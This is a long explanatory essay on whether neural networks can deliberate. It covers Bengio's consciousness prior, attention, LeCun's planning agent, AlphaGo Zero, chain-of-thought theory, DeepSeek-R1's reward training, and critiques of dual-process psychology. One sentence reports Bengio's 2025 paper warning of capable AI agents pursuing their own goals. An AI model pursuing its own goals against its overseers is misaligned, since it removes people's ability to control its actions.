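By 2019 learning methods were far stronger, and Bengio thought it was time for networks to move beyond intuition. His slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), divide cognition in two. System 1 is intuitive, fast, unconscious, non-linguistic and habitual, and Bengio labelled it "Current DL". System 2 is slow, logical, sequential, conscious, linguistic and algorithmic, and includes planning and reasoning. He labelled it "Future DL". Evans and Stanovich would call most of these features typical rather than defining. Bengio's test for System 2 is whether people can put the thinking into words.

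Bengio's interest in System 2 came from a weakness of System 1. Standard training assumes that new cases will resemble the training examples, and networks often fail when they don't. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, describe a driver who can chat to a passenger on the way home from work but has to stop talking and think when a road block appears. People handle such surprises by recombining what they know, sometimes in ways unlike anything they have experienced. Bengio's examples include a person who escapes from a car by smashing the window with a headrest.

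The proposed mechanism comes from *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017). A prior is an assumption that a learner brings to the data, and "consciousness" here means only what a person can report, not what experience feels like. The mechanism draws on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. In that theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, but only a few items at a time enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all the processes.

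Bengio's network would accordingly have two internal states. The large unconscious state, h, holds everything the network has currently worked out about its situation. The tiny conscious state, c, holds a few items picked from it:

c(t) = C( h(t), c(t−1), m(t−1), z(t) )

Here t is the current moment, m is memory and z is random noise. The function C chooses what to attend to now, given the whole unconscious state, the previous thought and memory. The noise lets the network try different thoughts in the same situation, which is useful for exploring plans. A series of such small states would make up a line of reasoning.

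This only works if a handful of facts is enough to predict something worth knowing. Bengio thinks this is true of the things people talk about. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few variables and is nearly always right, whereas three pixels of a photograph rarely settle the colour of a fourth. The mathematical form of the assumption is a sparse factor graph:

P(S) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … / Z

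P(S) is the probability of one combination of values for all the variables in the set S. Each factor f scores how well the values of a group of variables fit together, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Sparse" means that the groups are small.

Suppose one factor links dropping the ball to its landing on the ground, with a value of 99 if a dropped ball lands and 1 if it doesn't. If no other factor involves the landing, a dropped ball lands with probability 99 / (99 + 1), or 99 percent, regardless of its colour or the day of the week. Leaving out irrelevant links means the model needs far fewer numbers. Without any structure, each of the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no variables needs its own probability, whereas thirty factors that each link three variables need only 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

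The factor graph represents the network's beliefs, and attention selects a small part of the graph to use next. Bengio hoped that training under this assumption would lead a network to learn the kind of variables that words name.

The difficult part was training the attention. Rewarding the network for correct predictions would teach it to pick things that are trivially predictable. Bengio left this problem open and suggested that the learner's reward for acting well would ultimately have to determine what it attends to. The paper proposes toy experiments but reports none, so in 2017 the consciousness prior was a conjecture about what would help.

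### Attention and named objects

One ingredient already worked. Bengio's group had introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, and the transformer relies on it. In an ordinary layer, a unit always receives its input from the same units. With attention, each stored item has a key, which acts as its name, and a value, which is its content. A later unit sends out a query, and the network compares the query with every key:

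Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ multiplies the matching entries of each query and key and adds up the products to get a score. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each query, and the output is the average of the values with those weights.

Suppose Mary has the key (1, 0), meaning the lover, and John has the key (0, 1), meaning the loved one. The network looks up the lover with the query (4, 0). Mary scores 4 and John scores 0. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.94 and 0.06, so the network gets back a mix of 94 percent Mary and 6 percent John. A larger query, (10, 0), raises Mary's share above 99.9 percent. If Mary and John swap keys, the same query returns mostly John, with no change to the network's trained weights.

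Goyal and Bengio conclude that "attention implements variable binding", with the query acting as a variable and the returned value as its current content. They also note that attention blends items where a program would choose one, has no discrete types, and provides no way to reason about which pieces of knowledge to combine next. Blending is useful in training because it lets backpropagation compute how a small change in attention would change the error. But they cite evidence that networks handle unfamiliar situations better when their parts exchange discrete messages, which brings their proposal closer to symbols.

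Goyal and Bengio wanted rules to be as reusable as the slots. The rule that John looks for food when he is hungry applies only to John, but replacing John with a variable extends it to all humans. A network that learned the rule in this form would need only one set of weights for it.

Recurrent independent mechanisms, a design by Anirudh Goyal, Bengio and colleagues, put several of these ideas into a working network. The network consists of many small modules that each update their own state and interact only occasionally. Each module uses attention to choose its input from a set of objects with keys and values. Goyal and Bengio illustrate the benefit with bouncing balls. Each ball follows its own path until it hits another, so a prediction has to combine information about two balls only when they collide.

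According to the keynote slides, this design generalised better to situations unlike the training data. Bengio's team also used it to replace the standard recurrent network in a system that learned to play Atari games by trial and reward, and plotted the gain or loss for each game. These results are evidence that modules help with unfamiliar situations, but weak evidence about deliberation, since fast video games mostly call for well-practised reactions.

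### What Bengio kept from symbolic AI

The slides list what Bengio wanted from symbolic AI: systematic generalisation, knowledge in small exchangeable pieces, and the ability to handle variables, instances and references. He wanted to avoid the pitfalls of classical systems, which did not learn efficiently on a large scale, handled uncertainty badly, used symbols that were not grounded in perception, and searched through possibilities without a trained intuition to guide them.

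Bengio did not think that attaching a logic engine to a network would fix this. A network represents a concept as a pattern over many units, so what it learns about dogs partly carries over to wolves, whose pattern is similar. Turning the patterns into bare symbols before reasoning would lose this similarity, along with information about context and uncertainty. The argument about uncertainty is the weakest, because symbolic researchers have long added probabilities to logic. The loss of similarity is harder to answer. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), when an audience member called the approach a hybrid, Bengio said it did not combine symbolic AI with networks.

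### What became of these designs

Attention became standard, but most of the other ideas did not. In the 2022 revision of their paper, Goyal and Bengio reported much progress in learning representations of objects, said that the other ideas needed much more work, and called combining all the ideas in one system an open question. In 2019, Smolensky, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues added tensor product binding to a transformer and improved its results on school mathematics problems, but this did not become standard either. As far as is publicly known, no leading language model uses recurrent independent mechanisms or an explicit sparse factor graph. Many do send each token to only a few of their modules, but mainly to save computation.

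Goyal and Bengio had argued that more data and computing power would not be enough without further inductive biases. Language models have since become much better at reasoning with almost none of the designs on their list, so those designs mattered less than they expected. Their general claim is harder to judge, because they count the way a network learns as a possible inductive bias, along with its architecture, and developers changed the way models learn when they began rewarding them for long chains of thought. Bengio had guessed in 2017 that a network might learn what to attend to in roughly this way.

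In a *Financial Times* article in November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Bengio wrote that there was a chance that AI was about to close the gap to human-level reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about the danger of capable systems that pursue their own goals. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting. One part would generate theories about the world, another would use them to answer questions, and both would account for uncertainty. This split follows Goyal and Bengio's earlier work, which separated knowledge that people can state from the machinery that reasons with it. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, has been developing the idea since.

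### LeCun's two modes

LeCun also wanted networks to learn deliberation, but started from planning. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with two ways of choosing an action and compares them to Kahneman's two systems. In Mode-1, a network produces an action directly from the current situation. In Mode-2, the agent imagines a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome of each with a learned world model, and adjusts the sequence to minimize the total cost of the predicted outcomes.

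Suppose a cart stands at position 0 and should reach position 6 in two moves. The world model predicts that each move adds its length to the cart's position. The cost is the square of the distance still to go plus the squares of the two moves, which represent effort. If the cart stays put, the cost is 36. The slope of the cost shows that longer moves would lower it, so the planner lengthens both a little and repeats the calculation until each move is 2. The cart then ends at position 4, and the cost is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. This resembles training, except that the planner adjusts the moves instead of the network's weights.

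The agent then makes the first move, looks at the result and plans again. Solutions found this way can serve as training examples for Mode-1. For the cart, the fast network would learn to begin by moving a third of the distance and would no longer need to plan.

Mode-2 has one of the two features that Evans and Stanovich use to define deliberation, because the agent evaluates hypothetical situations and keeps them separate from its actual one. Bengio's small conscious state corresponds to the other feature, working memory. Neither mechanism needs hand-written rules. But Mode-2 depends heavily on its world model, and a planner that searches for the lowest cost will tend to find actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Following the gradient also works only when small changes in an action have small effects. Chess moves and proof steps are discrete, so the agent has to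 search through separate options, which LeCun's paper allows for.

The clearest test so far has been on robots. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, trained a network on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories not seen in training, picking up and placing objects by comparing the predicted results of possible movements with a picture of the goal. This shows that planning in a learned model works for short physical tasks, though these are very different from algebra. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models. He thinks language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, a much less favourable view of them than Bengio's.

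### Symbols as something learned

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, since even arithmetic requires knowing that (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 while 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. But they argue that engineers don't have to build this ability in. They note that backpropagation cannot adjust a module that works only with discrete symbols, and that forcing all reasoning through one would create a needless bottleneck.

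Browning, a philosopher, and LeCun base this on a view of human history. Marcus belongs to a school that takes symbol manipulation to be innate, with words and numerals as its outward expression. Browning and LeCun argue the reverse, that people first invented words, maps and rituals to coordinate with one another, and then learned to reason silently by using these public tools. On that view, a machine could also learn symbols by using them.

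Browning and LeCun's own example of a failure, from 2022, is the image generator DALL-E. Asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. The parts were all there, but the information about which went with which was lost, as it is in the plain sum of Mary and John. Marcus took such errors as proof that the system had no grasp of structure. Browning and LeCun think that reasoning with symbols comes in degrees, so they saw the errors as signs of a skill that was still incomplete. They also pointed out that critics had been announcing the limits of neural networks for decades, and that betting against the networks had not turned out well.

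Browning and LeCun's historical argument does not fully establish their view. Chimpanzees have also grown up among people who used signs, and one, Nim Chimpsky, learned only a few, so something in the human brain must make the learning possible. The seven-month-old infants who picked out the pattern in "ga na ga" also pose a problem for this view, because they had not yet learned any arithmetic or said a sentence. Browning and LeCun can reply that the innate part may be a general learning ability, which the infant experiment does not rule out.

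Marcus replied, also in Noema, that a hybrid system is still a hybrid even if it learned its symbols. He also accused the deep learning camp of changing its story. In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton ended an article in *Nature* by calling for new methods to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". The quotation supports Marcus, although a network that learns symbolic reasoning would still be doing it with operations on large vectors.

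### What Marcus and Bengio disagreed about

Marcus and Bengio had debated this for two hours at Bengio's institute in Montreal on 23 December 2019, twelve days after Bengio's keynote. According to AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020), they found common ground on systems that combine deep learning with other methods, but disagreed about terminology and history.

Marcus and Bengio continued the debate online for more than a week. Montreal.AI's page *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio* (2019) lists the exchange. Marcus wrote of a "deep learning pivot", Bengio responded and then posted a definition of deep learning, and Marcus published a last piece on terminology on New Year's Day. Marcus later told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had said in the debate that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Defined that way, deep learning would cover nearly any design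 made of networks, including one with all the machinery Marcus asks for.

Their lists of requirements are also close. Marcus wants operations over variables, structured representations, and a distinction between individuals and kinds. Bengio wants networks that handle variables, references and instances, and that recombine small pieces of knowledge. They still disagree about whether engineers should build in the variables and rules or training should produce them, though both sides do some of each. Marcus expects a mind to learn many particular rules from examples if it starts with the machinery for variables. Bengio relies on attention, which engineers designed, but training determines what the keys stand for and which rules to apply.

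The practical difference is how exact the built-in machinery should be. An ordinary program that looks up the lover gets only Mary, while attention gets a mixture that might be 94 or 99.9 percent Mary, with a trace of John. Later layers can learn to remove the trace, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

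## The case that deliberation is intuition applied repeatedly

Bengio and LeCun expected networks to need new designs before they could deliberate. Other researchers think ordinary designs are enough. On their view, one pass through a trained network gives a quick judgement, and the network deliberates by making many such judgements, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, made the case for quick judgements in a 2014 talk. Biological neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only a few steps in a row in a fraction of a second, and a large network with ten layers should be able to do whatever a person does in that time. A problem that takes a person an hour would then need more passes through the same kind of network.

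### Learning from search in Hex

The first strong evidence came from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, taught a network to play Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Their method, Expert Iteration, pairs a fast "apprentice" with a slow "expert". The apprentice is a network that looks at a position once and picks a move. The expert is a tree search, a program that tries thousands of possible continuations before it chooses. Training repeats four steps.

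1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and picks a move.
3. The apprentice trains to predict the expert's choices.
4. The improved apprentice steers the expert's next searches towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

Before starting this loop, Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulated games for every move. The trained network chose each move in one quick judgement, with no lookahead, and won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used the network to guide the search. This halved the search's speed, but the guided search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent against the original.

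After the loop had run longer, the system played MoHex, a former champion program with a hand-made theorem prover that rules out inferior moves. Expert Iteration won 75.3 percent of games when both sides ran 10,000 simulations. It still won 55.6 percent when MoHex had four seconds per move, more than six times as long as Expert Iteration used.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same idea for the much harder game of Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned only from games against itself. Its single network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win) that estimates who will win.

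Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move that led there. To decide which move to follow, the program takes the one with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's initial estimate of how good the move is, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the sum of these counts over all moves. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

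Suppose a position has only two legal moves, A and B, and c is 1. The network's first guess gives A 90 percent and B 10 percent, but B is the better move. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, and every simulation through B returns 0.3. An untried move has a Q of 0. Once the first simulation has gone to A, the next eleven do too. By then A's score has dropped to 0.1 + 0.9 × √12 / 13 = 0.340, while B's has risen to 0.1 × √12 = 0.346. The thirteenth simulation therefore tries B and finds the higher value. After 1,600 simulations, the number that AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training, about 89 percent have gone to B.

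Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its move probabilities come closer to these shares and its value comes closer to the game's actual result. In the example, the network would learn to favor B before any search, so its next search would begin roughly where this one ended.

After three days of training, a first version beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for 40 days and measured how much its strength depended on the search. On the Elo scale they used, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games.

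| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, one look per move | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points here. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The top two rows show that AlphaGo Fan needed networks, a search and 176 graphics processors to reach a level that AlphaGo Zero's network, trained on the results of its own searches, nearly matched with one evaluation of the board.

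### Is tree search already a symbolic program?

The obvious objection is that the network did not do this on its own, because people wrote the tree search. The search works on discrete moves, keeps exact counts and stores a tree of positions. AlphaGo Zero also received the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the result of each move. Kautz used the original AlphaGo as the example of a symbolic program that calls a network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise matches learning and connectionism with System 1, and planning and symbols with System 2.

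Defenders can reply that all of AlphaGo Zero's knowledge of good play is in the network, not the search. But a program can be general and still be symbolic, just as the rules of algebra contain no knowledge of bats and balls. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, looked ahead using a model it had learned instead of the rules of the game, but it kept the handwritten tree search. The games are good evidence that repeating a quick judgement makes it far stronger, but they don't show that a network can manage the repetition by itself.

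### What one pass cannot do

A language model needs only a simple loop that feeds its own text back to it. The model itself determines what to write, including which possibilities to try. In theory, the loop adds to what the model can compute because a network has a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a single pass allows a limited number of steps in a row, however long the input is.

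The parity of a string of 1s and 0s is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A neural network can find the parity of 1 0 1 1 0 1 by writing the running answer after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the new digit, so the network has just four cases to learn, and a million digits need only a million easy steps. If the network can't write down intermediate answers, it must do the whole computation within its layers. A ten-layer network that handled one digit per layer could process only ten digits. If it instead combined digits in pairs, and then pairs of pairs, it could process 1,024.

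A network with attention can compute parity by a shortcut. The order of the digits doesn't matter, and attention can process the whole input at once, so the network can count the 1s and check whether the count is odd. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single layer is enough in practice.

In the shell game, the order of the swaps matters. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves it in third place. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order leaves it in second place, so counting the swaps isn't enough to find the ball. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version with 60 possible arrangements. Without written steps, a two-layer network could follow about the first 8 moves, a four-layer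 network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110, whatever the length of the sequence. With one written step per move, a four-layer network was always right on sequences of up to 128 moves, the longest tested.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer's expressive power depends on the number of steps it writes for an input of length n.

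| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what a shallow circuit can, which excludes tasks like the shell game |
| About log n | Little more; it still cannot tell whether one-way links connect two points |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute while reading the input once |
| Some power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

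The limits rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and the positive results use a slightly idealised transformer. Still, the last row means that the loop removes the limit on serial work for every problem computer scientists usually call tractable. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for school mathematics. Unless one of the same conjectures is false, no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can directly give the value of every long arithmetic expression. But a five-layer network whose size does not grow with the problem can write out the solution line by line. They say the loop raises the network's "effective depth" in proportion to the number of steps.

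Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and two standard programming problems, with a million examples each. Three-layer networks were nearly perfect when the examples included the intermediate steps. Networks trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy, even with more layers. One network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

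### Where the steps come from

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a harder version of parity, in which only some of the digits count and the network has to discover which. If the training data gives only the final answers, the usual method of adjusting weights fails on long inputs, because a nearly correct choice of digits looks no better than a completely wrong one. When the data included the intermediate parities, their one-layer transformer learned the task after a single adjustment. So the written steps help with learning as well as computing, but in this experiment the researchers had to supply them.

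Language models learn their steps mostly from the people who wrote the text they train on. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) therefore argues that a chain of thought is "constrained imitation" of reasoning patterns. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) raises the related worry that a model writing out steps may drift towards the biases it already had. The argument from imitation explains where a model gets its steps but explains little about what the steps do. A network that has learned from people to write "odd, odd, even" has still computed the parity. The worry about bias is more serious, since a chain can look like an argument but serve only to justify the first guess.

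*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more favorable comparison, to people who think out loud and whose spoken steps feed back into their reasoning. The text acts as a kind of working memory and also lets the model entertain a supposition, by writing "suppose the ball costs 10 cents" and following the consequences. But only the words mark this as a supposition. Nothing in the loop stops the model from later treating it as a fact, so the model has to learn to keep suppositions and facts apart.

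### Training by reward

Reasoning models learn to use the loop through trial and reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. The first stage, called R1-Zero, began with a language model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics and programming and told it to reason first and answer afterwards. Ordinary computer programs compared its mathematical answers with the known ones and ran its code on tests. The model earned rewards for correct results and for keeping to the requested format, regardless of how it reasoned.

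The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training scores each one relative to the others. Suppose it writes four and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. The right solution scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right solution a little more likely and every token of the wrong ones a little less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

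During training, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. Its solutions became longer, and it increasingly went back to check its work or try another approach, although DeepSeek did not reward that directly. Its original training text presumably contained many examples of people doing this, so the reward may have strengthened existing habits rather than created new ones.

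R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a small set of readable solutions and applied the rewards again. It then trained on a large collection of the model's own best work, along with ordinary writing tasks, and finished with another round of rewards. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same contest.

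DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's but gave it up, because text has too many possible continuations at each point and it was hard to train a network to judge a half-finished solution. DeepSeek's model is the best answer to the objection about games, because it explores within the text it writes, with no handwritten search. Symbolic programs mattered in training because they marked the answers, but the finished model works without them. This puts it close to Kautz's type 4, in which a symbolic system provides the training and the network does the task alone.

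Those scores are now out of date. In December 2026 the strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, reason at length before answering hard questions. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Anyone who expected that repeated prediction would not get beyond intuition has to explain this progress. It is less clear how much of the progress comes from the network alone, because these models often use code, search tools and proof checkers.

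### The Bitter Lesson

Many people who hold this view appeal to "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward. Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but then progress levels off. Sutton's cases include chess, where massive search beat programs built on human understanding, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay advises researchers to build systems that can discover things, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

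The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson" that the networks behind the success in computer vision are full of human insight. Their designers made them apply the same weights everywhere in a picture, because an object's position doesn't change what it is. Sharing weights in this way also lets a network copy odd numbers after seeing only even ones. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued that learning from scratch works better where data are plentiful or a simulator can generate them without limit, as in Go, but that built-in knowledge would remain valuable where data are scarce.

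Both criticisms are fair, and they narrow the lesson without overturning it. It holds up well as a warning against writing down detailed knowledge of a subject, such as opening moves or grammar rules. It is much weaker as a case against general structure, such as shared weights or attention. It also doesn't count against symbols as such, because Sutton names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and search is one of the oldest symbolic methods. Belle and Marcus could accept most of the essay. Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear case of the lesson. In a 2025 interview, Sutton said that they take in vast amounts of human knowledge from text, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

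### When longer reasoning hurts

If deliberation is repeated intuition, more repetition should help or at least do no harm, but sometimes it does harm. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. A typical question asks where someone will look for an object that was moved after they left the room. Harder versions ask where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla will look. The clearest comparisons are between closely related models, or two settings of the same model, with and without long reasoning. Each cell gives the share of correct answers without long reasoning, then with it.

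| Models | HiToM (beliefs about beliefs) | ToMATO (conversations) | ToMBench (many mental states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.694, 0.549 | 0.782, 0.749 | 0.763, 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 0.558, 0.481 | 0.705, 0.648 | 0.674, 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 0.586, 0.680 | 0.732, 0.714 | 0.754, 0.775 |

OpenAI's o3 has a setting for how much effort to spend on reasoning. Its accuracy on HiToM fell from 0.838 at the lowest setting to 0.693 at the highest, but the setting made almost no difference on the other two tests. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM were concentrated in answers of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

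The output limit may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. Some of the long failures could be answers that the limit cut off. It could also account for some of o3's decline if it covered the model's hidden reasoning. This explanation would also fit another of their results. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose to 0.706, better than with unlimited thinking or none.

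When Gong and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better, which a cut-off doesn't so easily explain. The models' written reasoning suggested that, with options available, they had been looking for the most plausible one instead of working out who knew what. Moderate reasoning did help. Simply asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its score on HiToM from 0.665 to 0.723.

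The two settings of Qwen3-32B also succeeded on partly different questions. On the hardest questions in HiToM, which involve four levels of belief about belief, both settings solved the same 58, long reasoning alone solved another 49, and the quick answer alone solved another 39. Choosing the right setting for every question would therefore have given 146 correct answers, compared with 107 for always reasoning at length and 97 for always answering quickly. Ganapini and colleagues used a separate module to make that choice. A network without one would have to learn when to stop thinking as well as how to think.

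## The case against dividing thought in two

The positions described so far all assume that human thinking comes in two kinds. Psychologists have argued about that since the 1990s. Some critics would drop the division, while others keep it but deny that intuition and deliberation produce different answers. A group of philosophers argues that automatic thinking already uses symbols, in which case symbols cannot be what sets deliberation apart.

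### Features that do not line up

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, objected that the features the popular theory gives to intuition, such as being unconscious, effortless and unintended, often fail to occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, pointed out that six either-or features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two of those combinations would occur if the features always went together.

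Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that the features correlate, and that psychologists should give up the division. The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* collects some of their counterexamples. A skilled typist finds the keys unconsciously but always starts typing intentionally. In the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" comes to mind uncontrollably, and no experiment has got people to think first of 8 or 13 cents. But it comes to mind only when someone is trying to solve the problem, so it is also intentional.

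The typist is not a counterexample under the narrower definition that Evans and Stanovich had already adopted. Melnikoff and Bargh reply that hardly anyone else holds such a narrow theory, and they quote its defenders relying again on the long list of features in their own articles. They add that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions, so it can't be a theory.

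That last argument does not apply to Evans and Stanovich, who predict correlations and also say when these should disappear. One of their examples is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every A has a 3 on its back? Most people pick the A alone, or the A and the 3. The right choice is the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10 percent of people choose correctly, and they tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Evans and Stanovich expect this link to weaken when the content makes the answer obvious, and with certain realistic versions of the puzzle it largely disappears.

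The objection that the definition of intuition covers too much is harder to answer. *The dual-process turn* (2016) discusses Sloman's version of this objection to the revised theories. They count everything from emotional reactions to well-practised rules as intuition, and Evans and Stanovich accept that this is a mixed collection. The word then mostly means "not deliberation", so saying that a machine has intuition tells us very little about how the machine works.

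Deliberation may not have many mechanisms of its own either. To work out 17 × 24, you can find 10 × 24 = 240 almost automatically, hold it in working memory, find 7 × 24 = 168 and add the two to get 408. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* generalises from cases like this, arguing that deliberation consists largely of intuitive steps linked by working memory. It quotes Evans, who in 2012 compared deliberative systems to "ad hoc committees" that form to deal with a problem and then disband. Anyone who accepts this can keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation and still agree with the researchers who say that deliberation is intuition applied repeatedly.

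### Rules on both sides

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and often the same ones. Gigerenzer often gives the example of a fielder who catches a high ball by adjusting running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, usually without knowing it. Pilots explicitly learn a closely related rule, that another aircraft is on a collision course if it stays at the same spot on the windscreen.

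Evans and Stanovich agree that intuition follows rules in a loose sense, because anything a computer can model does. But they deny that two processes must share a mechanism just because both follow rules. In this loose sense, "rule-based" doesn't distinguish between machines either, since a neural network runs on rules for multiplying and adding.

Their main evidence is belief bias. In experiments from 1983, people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One argument had the premises "nothing addictive is inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive", and the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, and 71 percent of participants accepted it. The table gives the share who accepted each kind of argument.

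| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief clearly matter here. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see a conflict between two rules, which doesn't require a second kind of thinking. Evans and Stanovich point out that when people must answer quickly or hold something else in memory, belief influences them more and logic less. If these constraints only made the task harder, people would guess more, and both influences would shrink.

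A critic can reply that people use a simpler rule when they can't manage a more demanding one. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible, partly because brain scans show different regions at work when people follow logic and when they follow belief. But the evidence from brain scans is mixed. In *Do Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Rely On Two Distinct Neural Systems?*, Mega, Gigerenzer and Volz (2015) scanned people as they judged, either intuitively or deliberately, whether emotional expressions on faces were genuine. They found that the two ways of judging shared brain networks, with some differences, and concluded that one unified model fits better than two systems.

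All this shows that some answers depend on working memory more than others do. Data may not be able to settle whether that is a difference in kind or only in degree, as the psychologist Wim De Neys argued in 2021. The philosopher Aliya Dewey thinks it can become a question that data can settle. In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, Dewey suggests asking whether people bring in extra mental resources all at once or gradually. If they do so all at once, the next question is whether the procedures they use before and after that point differ in interesting ways. Dewey puts the burden of proof on those who believe in two kinds of thinking, and leaves the answer open.

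### Right answers without deliberation

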